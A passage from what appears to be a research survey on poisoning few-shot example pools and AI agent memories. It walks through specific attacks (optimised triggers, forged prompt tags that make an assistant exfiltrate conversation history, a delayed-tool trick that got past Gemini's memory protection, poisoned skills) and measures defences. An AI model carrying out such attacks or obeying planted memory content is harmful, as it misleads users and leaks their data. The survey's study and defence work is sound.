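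Srivastava and He tested the attack on a data-analysis agent from the MetaGPT framework, using GPT-4o and 12 ordinary requests. Of the 48 records the agent retrieved, 23 (47.9%) were poisoned. The agent combined word-overlap and embedding retrieval, so a poisoned record could get into the prompt by ranking highly in either. They conclude that the agent adopts the unsafe shortcuts, but they measured only retrieval, the first of the two conditions for a successful attack.

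The experiment also relies on strong assumptions. The attacker wrote the 100 harmless records as well as the ten harmful ones, so the harmful records did not have to compete with the agent's real history. The attack also assumes that the agent will run code from a stranger's file, which is a more urgent security problem than poisoned memory.

### When the memory rewrites what it stores

AgentPoison and MINJA assume that the memory keeps each record as written. Many newer systems instead use a language model to extract the important facts from a conversation, rewrite them and discard the rest. This can remove a trigger that seems meaningless, separate the trigger from the harmful content, or break up a chain of false reasoning.

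Wang and colleagues tested the older attacks on three such systems, A-Mem, LangMem and Mem0. They built a personal assistant, a medical agent and a financial agent, and gave each a memory of 2,000 genuine entries. The attack success rate is the share of queries containing the trigger (for MINJA, the targeted queries) where the final answer followed the attacker's content.

| Attack | Plain storage | Memories that extract and rewrite |
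|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | 43–72% | 0–31% |
| MINJA | 6–45% | 1–26% |
| MemPoison | 92–99% | 77–95% |

The comparison somewhat favours MemPoison. Wang and colleagues adapted AgentPoison to work through conversation, although it was designed for an attacker who can write directly to memory. Their standard setting also plants only one entry, whereas MINJA normally builds up many records. Still, the older attacks did much worse on memories that rewrite entries than on plain storage, so a memory's design matters at least as much as its size.

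MemPoison, their own attack, gets past the rewriting by storing a fact instead of an example. The trigger looks like the name of a person, place or organisation, because language models tend to copy names exactly. A linking sentence makes the false claim depend on the name, so the memory keeps the two together. Without this sentence, the attack's success rate on Mem0 fell to zero.

Wang and colleagues also tried the attack on Hermes, an open-source agent. It succeeded every time with three of the models, 71% of the time with GPT-5.4 and 12% of the time with Claude Opus 4.6. In their earlier tests with a separate memory system, Claude Opus 4.6 followed the planted content 88% of the time. In Hermes, the model selects what to save, and Claude usually did not save the planted content. A model can therefore be good at keeping false information out of memory and still follow it once it is there.

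In *InjecMEM*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) store a command among the agent's records. The attacker sends one message with two parts. The first is a passage full of common words about a subject such as health, which helps the retriever find the record for many questions on that subject. The second is a short string of tokens that makes the model give a fixed answer. The attacker finds this string using the gradients of the agent's own model, and tests it at different positions in many long prompts because the position of a retrieved record varies.

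The command worked in 76.6% of the cases where the agent retrieved it from MemoryOS, a memory system that keeps the original text, and in 35.6% of all cases. The overall success rate on MemGPT, another memory system, was 18.1%. A string prepared on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters failed completely on the versions with 3 and 14 billion, although preparing it on two sizes together helped.

### Poisoning a skill with genuine successes

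Some agents combine records of several successful tasks into a skill, a general procedure that later prompts include instead of the individual records. This makes simple poisoning harder. In *SkillPoison*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) first tried two earlier attacks on two systems that build skills. Only three of the 36 attempts fully worked. In nine others, the system kept part of the harmful behaviour, and in the remaining 24 it rejected the material as unsafe.

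SkillPoison starts with behaviour that is correct in some situations. Suppose the shop's agent may replace a cheap part without asking for a photograph of the damage, but needs one for a whole machine. The attack would proceed in three steps:

1. The attacker selects successful tasks in which skipping the photograph was correct and made a real difference to the result. To measure the difference, the attacker substitutes another behaviour and counts how much of the output changes.
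2. A language model writes a note for each task that credits the success to skipping the photograph.
3. The attacker combines tasks from several categories, so that the behaviour appears to be a general rule.

Zhang and colleagues report a 95.71% success rate for attacks meant to produce a skill that applies a behaviour outside the situations where it is valid. The resulting skill might tell the agent never to ask for a photograph. Every task in the set is a genuine success, so checking the results would not expose the attack. Qiu and colleagues found a similar weakness in few-shot prompts, where correctly labelled examples could still teach a model the wrong rule.

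However, the attacker has to write the notes and influence which past tasks the system learns from. An ordinary customer could do neither, but a contractor who prepares the agent's training material might.

### Stored examples, facts and commands

These attacks all poison a memory, but only some of them work by demonstration:

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What later prompts contain |
|---|---|---|
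| AgentPoison | Write access and a trigger in the query | Worked examples |
| MINJA | Ordinary queries and a shared memory | Worked examples that include a false claim |
| MemoryGraft | A file whose code the agent runs | Worked examples |
| MemPoison | A conversation or document, and a trigger in the query | A false fact |
| InjecMEM | One message and the weights of the agent's model | A command |
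| SkillPoison | Control over which successes form a skill, and notes on them | A general rule drawn from examples |

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, June 2026) compares several kinds of stored content in one experiment. It first identifies four ways in which an agent writes to its memory: following an explicit instruction to save something, applying a standing rule about what is worth saving, summarising a long conversation, and turning a finished task into a skill. It then lists nine weaknesses that attackers can exploit. Two are in the model, such as its difficulty in tracking where a text came from, two are in the prompts, such as vague rules about what to save, and five are in the system's design, such as the lack of any check before storage.

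Dash and colleagues derive six classes of attack from these. Their benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 test cases, which they ran on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both using the model GPT-OSS-120B. They assume the attacker can only place text in material that the agent handles, such as emails, files and web pages, and they exclude shared memories.

The attack success rate measures how often the agent saved the harmful content. A second rate measures how often that content influenced a later session, counting only the cases where the agent had saved it.

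| Attack | OpenClaw: saved | OpenClaw: later influence | Hermes: saved | Hermes: later influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command to save something | 18.25% | 44.23% | 42.67% | 86.33% |
| Command that waits for a common reply from the user | 67.89% | 13.79% | 76.00% | 92.76% |
| Repetition, to survive summarising | 45.10% | 11.31% | 85.17% | 69.86% |
| False fact | 8.33% | 5.93% | 64.50% | 42.12% |
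| False record of a past success | 31.67% | 11.72% | 73.33% | 35.45% |
| Harmful step in a skill | not applicable | not applicable | 58.33% | 61.67% |

The averages across the two agents are 50.46% for saving and 41.05% for later influence. Multiplying the two rates for each attack gives the success rate of the whole attack, which was about 5% on OpenClaw and 43% on Hermes.

The false record of a past success most closely resembles a poisoned demonstration. Both agents saved it more often than content that came with a direct command, but it influenced their later behaviour much less often. On Hermes, it had the least influence of all six, possibly because an example helps only with similar tasks, while a command can apply to any task.

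Dash and colleagues conclude that agents which save and retrieve more freely are easier to poison. Hermes saves more than OpenClaw and loads its memory into every new session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model decides to. This explanation is plausible, but comparing two agents that differ in many ways can't establish a general rule. The researchers also used only one model, and in the email, chat and web cases they gave the agent the harmful text in a labelled block instead of letting it find the text with its tools.

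### Do the attacks survive in a large memory?

The MINJA experiments used very small memories. EHRAgent began with four genuine records, and the other two agents began with none. Each test included 30 or 50 genuine queries and 10 or 15 attack queries. Even if each attack query added only one record, at least a fifth of the final memory was poisoned. Chen and colleagues had already noticed that almost every attack worked well against EHRAgent's four original records, so they enlarged its memory to 700 records.

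Dong and colleagues did vary the number of genuine queries, using three pairs of terms for each dataset. The table shows how often the false reasoning appeared in later answers:

| Genuine queries | Patients (MIMIC-III) | Drugs (eICU) | Products (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 68.9% | 95.6% | 98.9% |
| 50 | 61.1% | 87.8% | 97.8% |
| 75 | 44.4% | 82.2% | 96.7% |
| 100 | 31.1% | 88.9% | 97.8% |

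With patients, success fell by more than half. Dong and colleagues suggest that questions about different patients are short and similarly worded, so the retriever often returns records about the wrong patient. Drug and product names are more distinctive. A hundred records is still few for an agent in regular use, and the results for drugs and products don't show what would happen with thousands.

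In tests by Wang and colleagues with 2,000 genuine entries in plain storage, MINJA succeeded 45% of the time on the personal assistant, 29% on the financial agent and 6% on the medical agent. The planted text also appeared in answers to unrelated questions. The personal assistant's accuracy on these fell from 93% to 46%, which its users would soon notice.

Attacks with an optimised trigger remain much more effective when the memory holds many genuine records. AgentPoison worked with 23,000 records in the memory. A single MemPoison entry ranked first for more than 95% of queries containing the trigger, even among 7,000 genuine entries. The trigger moves the query into a part of the embedding space that contains almost nothing else, so adding genuine records elsewhere makes little difference. Without a trigger, the poisoned record has to outrank every genuine record on the same subject.

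InjecMEM has no trigger, and its results show this competition. The agent retrieved the planted message for about 61% of the first questions on the chosen subject, but for only about 35% over the first 50. The new competition came from the questions, which the agent also saved, because the other conversations that Tian and colleagues added during the test were about different subjects. A busy agent might receive 50 questions on one subject in a day.

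## What has been observed in deployed systems

In these experiments, researchers set up most of the example pools and agent memories themselves. The risk to real applications depends on whether untrusted people can add to the pools those applications use, and whether anyone tries.

### Can users add examples to a real pool?

Dong and colleagues, who designed the memory attack MINJA, describe retrieving past records by similarity as "widely adopted", but the only agents they name in their appendix on the subject are two research agents, RAP and EHRAgent. They also call it common practice to let user feedback decide what an agent stores, citing Waymo, ChatGPT and Alexa. But a company can collect feedback without putting one user's approved answers into another user's prompts.

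Instructions for developers are better evidence. According to LangChain, developers often use few-shot prompting to give agents a memory of past events. LangChain's *Few-shot prompting* lists four sources of examples: people who write them by hand, a stronger model, user feedback, and feedback from a model. It suggests turning every interaction that users rate positively into an example.

LangChain's *Optimization*, a tutorial for the company's LangSmith platform, shows how to build this. The sample application writes tweets:

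1. A user enters a topic, and the model writes a tweet about it.
2. The user rates the tweet.
3. If the rating is positive, a rule adds the topic and the tweet to a dataset of examples. If it is negative, another rule sends them to a queue where people can correct them.
4. For each new request, the program puts every example in the dataset into the prompt.

People review only the answers that users dislike, so an attacker can avoid review by approving a bad answer. Because the program uses the whole dataset, the planted example appears in every later prompt, no matter who sends the request, and doesn't have to outrank other examples.

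If the coffee machine shop used this design for an assistant that answers customers' questions, a hostile customer could persuade the assistant to promise a refund without a receipt and then approve the answer. That answer would become an example used in answering all the other customers. The customer can't write the answer directly, but neither could the attacker in MINJA, who got the agent to repeat a false claim instead.

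The tutorial is dated and uses GPT-3.5, but LangSmith still has the necessary functions. LangChain describes rules that automatically add the inputs and outputs of selected interactions to a dataset. A rule can also sample these interactions at random, but this gives little protection against a persistent attacker. At a sampling rate of 10%, someone who submits 20 approved interactions has an 88% chance of getting at least one into the dataset. If the developer has turned on similarity search, LangChain's software automatically indexes each new example so that a retriever can find it.

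*Using Feedback to Improve Your Application* (Gola, 2024) describes a public demonstration app that turned approved answers into examples. Each assistant in the app had its own dataset, so a bad example could affect only the people who used that assistant. It is unclear how many applications work this way. Gola wrote that most companies were struggling even to create a dataset of good examples, and developers can use such a dataset for testing or further training without putting it in a prompt.

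### Who shares an agent's memory?

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers AgentCore Memory, a memory service for agents. AWS's *Episodic memory strategy* advises developers to have the agent search for similar past episodes at the start of each task. For successful episodes, it suggests giving the agent only the main steps. These episodes therefore work as demonstrations, although the service first rewrites each one as a structured summary, which might remove part of an attack.

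The developer decides whether to store episodes by session, by user, or together for all users. If they are stored together, one user's session can supply a demonstration for another user's task. The service can also draw general lessons from many users' episodes. AWS advises developers to consider the privacy implications, but mixing users' data in this way would also help an attacker. In its security guidance, AWS warns about memory poisoning and makes customers responsible for preventing prompt injection in their applications.

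Some products limit who can write to a shared memory. Vanna, a tool that turns questions into database queries, saves successful interactions and adapts the saved queries to similar questions later. According to its online documentation, it saves only administrators' interactions by default, but the page is labeled as AI-generated placeholder text, so this is weak evidence.

Spotter, a data-analysis assistant sold by ThoughtSpot, answers common questions by following stored step-by-step workflows, or "recipes", that all users share. According to ThoughtSpot's *Memory permissions and governance*, people need a specific permission to write to shared memory from a conversation. A hostile employee might have this permission, but an outsider would not.

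Access controls also have to work as intended. In April 2026, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that a starter toolkit for Amazon's AgentCore gave agents excessive permissions. According to SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock 'Agent God Mode'*, any agent could read and poison the memory of every other agent in the same account, so an attacker who took over one agent would have the direct write access that AgentPoison assumes. Unit 42 reported a risky configuration, not an attack on a customer, and AWS replied that these automatically created permissions "should never be used in a production system".

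### Demonstrations on commercial products

Security researchers have planted content in the memories of several commercial products. Each demonstration proves that an attack is feasible on one version of a product, under conditions the researcher chose, but it can't show how often attackers try the method or succeed.

In February 2025, Johann Rehberger showed that a document could plant false facts in the long-term memory of Google's Gemini assistant. Gemini generally avoids using sensitive tools, apparently including the one that saves memories, while it processes untrusted content. Rehberger got around this protection by delaying the tool's use, as he describes in Embrace the Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*. Hidden instructions in the document made Gemini include in its summary a request to save certain details if the user replied with a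 common word such as "yes". The summary ended with a question that invited this reply.

When Rehberger replied, Gemini treated the request as the user's own and saved the false details, including that he was 102 years old and believed the earth is flat. Dash and colleagues later included this technique in their benchmark of memory attacks.

Rehberger ran the memory test on a personal account and reported no victims. Gemini displays a notice with a link to the saved information whenever it uses the memory tool, so an attentive user could spot the change. OECD's *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory* (2025), an entry in its AI incidents and hazards monitor, describes the corruption as permanent, although users can review what Gemini has saved. PromptRiskDB's *Planting Instructions for Delayed Automatic AI Agent Tool Invocation* classifies Rehberger's earlier work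 on delayed instructions as an "exercise", which also describes the memory test more accurately than the OECD entry does.

Rehberger reported the problem to Google in December 2024. Google rated its likelihood and impact as low, and Rehberger's account mentions no fix. After an earlier attack that used the same kind of delay to steal data, Google restricted the links that Gemini could display. According to Techzine, this blocked the known method of stealing data, but Google took no further steps against the delay technique.

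Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much* (October 2025) describes a test that planted commands instead of facts. The researchers built a travel assistant with Amazon Bedrock Agents, which can summarise each session and add the summary to the agent's instructions in later sessions. In the test, the attacker persuades the victim to give the assistant a link to a web page with hidden text. The assistant answers the victim's question normally, because the hidden text targets the summary, not the conversation.

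The hidden text contains forged tags that appear to end the record of the conversation, so the summarising model treats the lines that follow as its own instructions. A forged exchange between the user and the assistant then repeats the attacker's instructions, making the model more likely to include them in the summary. In later sessions, the assistant follows these instructions and secretly sends the user's conversation history to the attacker. Developers can keep the summaries for up to 365 days, so one visit to the page could affect the user's sessions for up to a year.

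Like the template attack on few-shot classifiers, the method forges the structure of the prompt, but it leaves a command in memory rather than a worked example.

This test did not affect real users either, and Unit 42 gave each user a separate memory. The assistant had little protection because Unit 42 left Bedrock Guardrails, Amazon's optional filter, turned off. Amazon replied that turning on the filter's policy against prompt attacks would protect the assistant effectively. Unit 42 does not consider the problem a flaw in Bedrock itself and reports no change to the product.

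In a test described in Zenity Labs' *Inside the Agent Stack*, a malicious tool server planted a command in the memory of an AgentCore agent, which then encrypted new sales leads in a customer database. Nassi, Cohen and Yair demonstrated 14 attack scenarios on Gemini assistants, including permanent memory poisoning. Their attacks used indirect prompt injection through emails, calendar invitations and shared documents, rather than false few-shot examples.

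### Real attempts to influence assistants

Dash and colleagues cite the Gemini and Bedrock tests and a Microsoft report as "real-world incidents", but only the Microsoft report describes attempts on the public. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. It found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, that tried to put promotional content into an assistant's memory. The companies were all legitimate businesses, in more than a dozen industries including finance, health and legal services, and one sold security products.

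The companies typically hid the prompts behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking a button opened the user's assistant with a ready-made request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. The assistant received both instructions as if the user had written them. The most aggressive messages contained complete advertising copy. A free software package and website plugins can create these buttons, so companies need little technical skill to add them.

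These companies planted facts and commands rather than demonstrations, but the report shows that ordinary businesses will tamper with an assistant's memory when doing so takes little effort and might increase sales. A manufacturer could have the same motive to plant favourable examples in the shop's review classifier.

Microsoft counted attempts. It does not report how many people clicked the links or how many memories changed, and it notes that the results varied between assistants and over time. The count may also be too low, because a link behind a website button appears in email only if someone sends it. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) reports over 50 companies, apparently mistaking the number of prompts for the number of companies.

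Microsoft says it has added protections to its assistant, Copilot, including filters for known attacks, measures to distinguish users' instructions from outside content, and a page where users can view and delete saved memories. In several cases, Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. It does not describe any changes other companies made to their assistants.

### No confirmed attack on an example pool

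None of the sources consulted describes a confirmed real-world attack on a few-shot example pool. News archives and incident databases were not searched systematically, so a published case may exist. However, Dash and colleagues study false records of past successes, so they would have had good reason to cite one. The three cases they present as real-world incidents all involve planted facts or commands.

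An attack on an example pool could easily go unnoticed. Microsoft advises companies to search for links containing words such as "remember" and "trusted source", but a false demonstration doesn't need such words. A mislabelled review looks like an employee's mistake, and the wrong answer it causes looks like an ordinary model error. To find the cause, the operator would have to know which examples were in the prompt and who had supplied them. Once somebody suspected the dataset, LangSmith could help with part of this, because according to LangChain it saves a new version of a dataset after every change.

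Routine tests might not reveal the attack either. Gola suggests that developers could also use approved interactions as a test set. If the planted answer were in that set, a model that repeated it would be marked correct. A company that did discover the attack might prefer not to disclose it.

Such attacks are also likely to be rare. Many applications use a fixed list of examples that only the developer can edit. Others keep a separate memory for each user, so attackers who submit ordinary queries can poison only their own. Better models may also reduce the number of targets, since LangChain has informally observed that these models need fewer examples to perform well.

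Poisoning examples is also an uncertain way to achieve a specific goal. An attacker who gets an example into a pool often can't tell whether the program selects it or whether it changes any answers. With a planted command, the attacker can state the goal directly and test the command first on a personal account with the same assistant. For a company that only wants more recommendations, adding a ready-made button to its website is much easier than working out how an application chooses its examples.

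## Tests of the defences

A defender can clean up the text of the examples, add better examples to the prompt, limit the influence of any single example, or control what enters the example pool. Researchers studying few-shot prompts have most often tested the first two approaches, while work on AI agents concentrates on the last.

### Filtering and rewriting the examples

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Odd suffixes and misspellings should raise it, so a program could reject examples above a set limit. He, Xu and colleagues measured perplexity for examples poisoned by ICLPoison, their attack on the model's hidden states. They calculated it as the average negative logarithm of each token's probability. On SST-2, clean reviews averaged 5.48, compared with 6.66 for reviews poisoned with synonyms, 7.45 for those with changed characters and 7.75 for those with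 added suffixes.

They did not set a limit or count how many poisoned examples one would stop, but the synonyms look hard to catch. The clean average has a reported margin of 1.16. If that margin is the spread between reviews, and the spread is roughly normal, a limit that stopped half of the synonym-poisoned reviews would also reject about 15% of the clean ones.

They also had GPT-4 paraphrase the examples before Llama2-7B used them. These are the averages over their five datasets:

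| Examples in the pool | Accuracy before paraphrasing | Accuracy after paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 72.3% | 71.6% |
| Random labels | 57.9% | 59.1% |
| Poisoned synonyms | 15.5% | 40.4% |
| Poisoned characters | 21.9% | 50.0% |
| Poisoned suffixes | 15.2% | 65.0% |

Paraphrasing undid most of the damage from suffixes, probably because GPT-4 drops text that adds no meaning. Synonyms kept more of their effect because they are part of the meaning. Paraphrasing did almost nothing against random labels, because the fault is in the labels rather than the text. Paraphrasing takes one call to a strong model for each stored example, and the program can make these calls in advance.

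Two older defences look for triggers. ONION deletes each word in turn and permanently removes those whose absence makes the text much less surprising. Back-translation translates the text into another language and back. The designers of ICLAttack, the backdoor that keeps every label correct, tested both against their trigger sentence, along with three other defences. The results are averages over five OPT models with up to 30 billion parameters, on SST-2:

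| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.69% | 94.25% |
| ONION | 88.42% | 86.97% |
| Back-translation | 88.55% | 93.64% |
| Rewriting with a set sentence structure | 79.10% | 67.65% |
| Extra clean examples | 91.95% | 83.67% |
| An instruction meant to counter bias | 90.10% | 94.41% |

ONION's average improvement comes from one model, OPT-30B, where the attack success rate fell from 85.15% to 44.66%. On the other four models, the average rate rose from 96.5% to 97.6%.

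The trigger sentence passes these checks because it consists of ordinary words, so ONION finds no single word that stands out, and back-translation preserves its meaning. Both defences process one text at a time, but the harmful pattern is spread over several examples, since the sentence appears only in negative reviews. A program could instead search the whole pool for phrases that always come with the same label. An unpoisoned pool also contains many of these, such as "waste of money", so a person would have to review the results.

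### Shuffling the reasoning

BadChain, which plants a false step in worked solutions, depends on the model copying that step after the genuine ones. The BadChain paper tested a defence that tries to break this sequence by shuffling the steps within each demonstration, and a stronger version that shuffles all the words in the steps. The table gives results for GPT-4, with accuracy measured on clean demonstrations to show how much each defence reduces it when there is no attack.

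| Task | Success: no defence | Success: steps shuffled | Success: words shuffled | Accuracy: no defence | Accuracy: steps shuffled | Accuracy: words shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 97.0% | 37.7% | 0.4% | 91.2% | 83.6% | 53.5% |
| CSQA (multiple choice) | 99.6% | 63.4% | 5.3% | 86.2% | 86.4% | 82.4% |
| StrategyQA (yes or no) | 99.1% | 48.7% | 0.7% | 82.8% | 81.1% | 79.0% |
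| Letter (joining last letters) | 92.6% | 75.6% | 20.9% | 97.0% | 83.3% | 61.8% |

BadChain concludes that neither version is an effective defence. That is fair for arithmetic, where shuffling the words lowered accuracy by almost 38 points. But on the multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, shuffling the words nearly eliminated the planted step and lowered accuracy by less than 4 points. The attack's measured success rate would not include a reversed yes-or-no answer without the planted step, though.

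### Adding clean examples

ICLShield follows from the Bayesian account of backdoors, in which clean examples strengthen the model's belief in the true task. Ren and colleagues add examples from a trusted dataset to a prompt that may be poisoned. The defender does not need to know the trigger or which examples are bad. The program chooses the additions in two ways:

1. Half are the trusted examples whose embeddings are closest to those of the suspect demonstrations. They may contain wording similar to the trigger, but with a correct label.
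2. Half are the trusted examples whose correct labels the model predicts with the most confidence when it has the suspect demonstrations in its prompt.

Tests on GPT-NEO-1.3B suggested that six additions were a good compromise between protection and prompt length. The effects of the two selection rules overlap. On SST-2, the attack success rate was 43.89% with similarity alone, 38.50% with confidence alone and 35.97% with both.

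Ren and colleagues tested 11 open models with 1.3 to 66 billion parameters against ICLAttack, BadChain or both. On average, ICLShield lowered the attack success rate by 29.14 percentage points, compared with 3.47 for ONION and 3.06 for back-translation. Their summary gives the average advantage over these defences as 26.02%. Some of the results against ICLAttack on SST-2 were:

| Model | Success before | Success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
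|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 93.26% | 33.11% | 92.63% | 93.39% |
| Llama-3-8B | 47.63% | 17.16% | 94.73% | 94.40% |
| OPT-6.7B | 99.78% | 30.36% | 91.27% | 86.33% |
| OPT-30B | 99.67% | 35.20% | 87.97% | 85.61% |
| OPT-66B | 100.00% | 76.35% | 87.64% | 68.59% |

ICLShield worked well on the Llama models but badly on OPT-66B, where accuracy fell by 19 points and the trigger still worked most of the time. On news topics, it cut the average attack success rate across four GPT-style models from 59.6% to 10.2%, but average accuracy also fell, from 70.7% to 58.5%.

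Against BadChain on GSM8K, ICLShield reduced how often the planted step appeared from 86.28% to 14.86% with Llama-2-7B, but only from 98.33% to 64.29% with Llama-3-8B. The results table for these tests omits accuracy on ordinary questions, so the defence's effect on that accuracy is unknown.

Ren and colleagues could not access the probabilities and embeddings of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so for these models they reused examples selected on open models. They report that the attack success rate fell by 46.15% on SST-2 and 84.85% on AG's News. These are relative reductions, whereas most of their figures for open models are in percentage points. The average falls were 3.2 and 7.4 percentage points, because the attack had succeeded only 6% to 12% of the time before the defence. Some of those successes were probably ordinary classification errors.

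The choice of examples seems to matter. On OPT-6.7B, the attack success rate was 99.23% with the clean examples added in ICLAttack's tests, compared with 30.36% with ICLShield. The two experiments may also differ in how many examples they added and where.

ICLShield's effectiveness depends on its trusted dataset being clean. If the coffee machine shop drew its "clean" reviews from the same pool that a contractor had poisoned, the similarity rule would favour other planted reviews, because they contain the same trigger as the suspect ones. The confidence rule might favour them too, since the poisoned prompt makes the model confident of the contractor's label for such reviews. The shop therefore needs a separate set of reviews that the contractor cannot edit.

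A team with a set of trusted examples could also discard the suspect ones and build its prompt from the trusted set alone. Ren and colleagues do not compare ICLShield with this simpler option. ICLShield makes more sense when the suspect examples contain something the trusted set lacks, such as a specialist's worked solutions.

### Clean examples for a poisoned model

Clean demonstrations can also counteract a backdoor in a model's weights. Mo, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Test-time Backdoor Mitigation for Black-Box Large Language Models with Defensive Demonstrations*, consider a developer who rents access to a model that someone else may have poisoned. The developer can't inspect or retrain the model but controls the prompt. ICLShield addresses the opposite case, a sound model given suspect examples.

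Mo and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on datasets in which 10% of the examples were poisoned. They then gave it five clean examples per class, chosen at random or by similarity to the query. In a third version, ChatGPT had written an explanation for each label.

When the trigger was a rare word, random examples cut the attack success rate on SST-2 from 99.12% to 17.28%, similar examples cut it to 29.71%, and explained examples cut it to 10.31%. A trigger sentence was harder to defend against, and explained examples lowered its success rate only from 99.01% to 52.85%. On TREC, the set of question types, explained examples lowered the success rate of a trigger based on sentence structure from 100% to 0.20%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 97.2% to 88.6%.

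On SST-2, similar examples did worse than random ones whether the trigger was a rare word or a sentence, although similarity normally improves few-shot accuracy. Mo and colleagues assume that the example pool is clean, so these results provide little evidence about a poisoned one.

### Showing the model examples of attacks

A developer can also put attacked texts, with their correct labels, among the examples. DARD, the defence that Yu and colleagues propose, does this for retrieved examples. They altered 7,293 examples using three attacks that misspell or replace words, kept the 16,206 altered versions that fooled the model, and added them to the pool that the retriever searches. When a query has similar alterations, the retriever can find altered examples with correct labels.

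DARD was tested only on RTE. The attack success rate is the relative loss of accuracy, averaged over the three attacks. The undefended averages for SBERT and Instructor are calculated from the study's earlier results.

| Retriever | No defence | DARD | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, DARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 74.1% | 63.0% | 71.5% | 74.4% |
| SBERT | 88.2% | 58.5% | 72.2% | 72.2% |
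| Instructor | 82.5% | 71.7% | 73.3% | 71.3% |

Yu and colleagues report a 15% reduction by comparing DARD using SBERT with an undefended prompt using BM25. When both use the same retriever, the reduction is about 30 points for SBERT and 11 for each of the others. Training the model further on attacked examples achieved 60.5%, close to DARD's best result, with higher clean accuracy (77.2%), but it used much more memory.

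The test favours the defence. Yu and colleagues chose which examples to alter by retrieving the nearest neighbours of the test queries, but a developer would not have those queries in advance. They also prepared the defence for the same three attacks that they tested it against. The defence protects against altered queries, but it could be harmful if an attacker can write to the pool, because it relies on the stored labels being correct.

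He, Huang and colleagues tried a similar defence against the three attacks in *ICL-Evader*: a false claim about the text, a forged demonstration (the template attack) and harmful text hidden among harmless texts. They replaced about 10% to 15% of the 32 demonstrations with correctly labelled attacked texts. This table shows the attack success rate on Llama 3.1 without and with the defence, measured as the drop in recall on the harmful class in percentage points.

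| Task | Clean accuracy | False claim | Template | Buried text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 90.4% → 88.0% | 62.2 → 4.6 | 88.4 → 88.4 | 83.2 → 26.2 |
| Illicit promotions | 90.9% → 89.7% | 95.5 → 51.7 | 95.7 → 95.7 | 47.9 → 0.6 |
| Sentiment | 94.6% → 92.5% | 95.3 → 5.8 | 95.3 → 95.3 | 95.3 → −2.6 |

The defence had few drawbacks and greatly weakened two of the attacks. It had no effect on the template attack, in which the model labels a different text, so being able to label the real text correctly does not help.

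He, Huang and colleagues designed another defence for this attack, which replaces the words "Question" and "Answer" in the prompt with random strings that the attacker can't guess. In the introduction they credit it with a reduction of up to 99.1%, but their results show no reduction in any of 18 tests. This is consistent with the earlier results on toxic comments, where the attack succeeded with every forged layout. Adding random tags around the query did not help either, and it lowered accuracy on illicit promotions by up to 20 points.

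A written warning that the last message might contain false claims or extra questions and answers also had no measured effect on the template attack. Inserting the longest warning twice lowered accuracy on illicit promotions by 14.5 points.

Combining all three defences worked better. The remaining success rates below are calculated from the reported reductions:

| Task and settings | Accuracy lost | False claim | Template | Buried text |
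|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 2.5 points | −4.5 | 42.5 | −4.7 |
| Toxic comments, lower cost | 4.2 points | 8.8 | 88.4 | −11.6 |
| Toxic comments, stronger | 11.6 points | 5.0 | −5.2 | −11.6 |
| Illicit promotions, lower cost | 7.1 points | 65.4 | 63.4 | −4.4 |
| Illicit promotions, stronger | 11.0 points | 13.5 | −4.3 | −4.4 |

None of these rows matches the paper's summary, which describes a combination that effectively mitigates every attack while lowering accuracy by less than 5 points. The stronger settings stop the template attack but lower accuracy by more than 11 points on toxic comments and 11 on illicit promotions. The sentiment settings keep the loss under 5 points but leave the template attack almost half effective.

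The negative numbers mean that the model recognised more harmful texts under attack than without one, and in several cases it recognised all of them. A likely reason is that the attacks disguise only harmful texts, so every attacked demonstration carries the harmful label. The model may have learned to treat the disguise as a sign of harm. At the coffee machine shop, a happy customer who ended a review with "this is a positive review!" might then be marked as negative. He, Huang and colleagues measured the defence's side effects only on unaltered texts, which would not reveal this kind of error.

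### Voting across separate groups

The defences so far rely on the model giving less weight to bad examples. A vote can limit the influence of these examples however much weight the model gives them. The program divides the pool of examples into separate groups, selects demonstrations from each, runs the model once per group and takes the most common label.

The idea comes from partition aggregation, which trains separate models on different parts of a training set, and from RobustRAG, which isolates retrieved documents from one another before combining the answers. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) applies the same approach to generated text. Besides its formal guarantees, it reports that splitting the training data and combining the results cut the success rate of practical backdoor attacks that poison training data from 40–48% to below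 6%. For retrieved demonstrations, Yu and colleagues list certified robustness, meaning a mathematical proof that a limited attack can't change the answer, as future work. The guarantee below is derived by applying the idea to an example pool and is not a published result for few-shot prompting.

It requires three conditions:

- **Fixed groups:** A record's group depends only on that record, for example on a permanent identification number. If the program dealt the records out in turn, one insertion could move all the later ones.
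- **Separate selection:** The choice of examples in a group depends only on that group and the query. With BM25, the program must calculate how rare each word is within each group and not across the whole pool.
- **Repeatable answers:** The model always gives the same label for the same prompt.

Under these conditions, a planted record enters exactly one group. The other groups' prompts and answers stay the same, so the record can change at most one vote. The same is true of a record that an attacker edits, as long as the edit doesn't move it to another group.

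Let n1 be the number of votes for the winning label, n2 the number for the runner-up and r the number of poisoned records. In the worst case, each poisoned record takes a vote from the winner and gives it to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. The winner is safe if:

```
n1 − n2 > 2r
```

Suppose the shop uses nine groups and a review gets seven votes for "negative" and two for "positive". One poisoned record could make the vote 6 to 3, and a second could make it 5 to 4, but the answer would still be "negative". A third could change the answer to "positive" by making the vote 4 to 5.

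Conversely, if the shop observes a 7 to 2 result and at most two records in its pool are poisoned, a clean pool would have given the same answer. That answer could still be wrong, because the guarantee covers only the attacker's influence, not the model's own mistakes.

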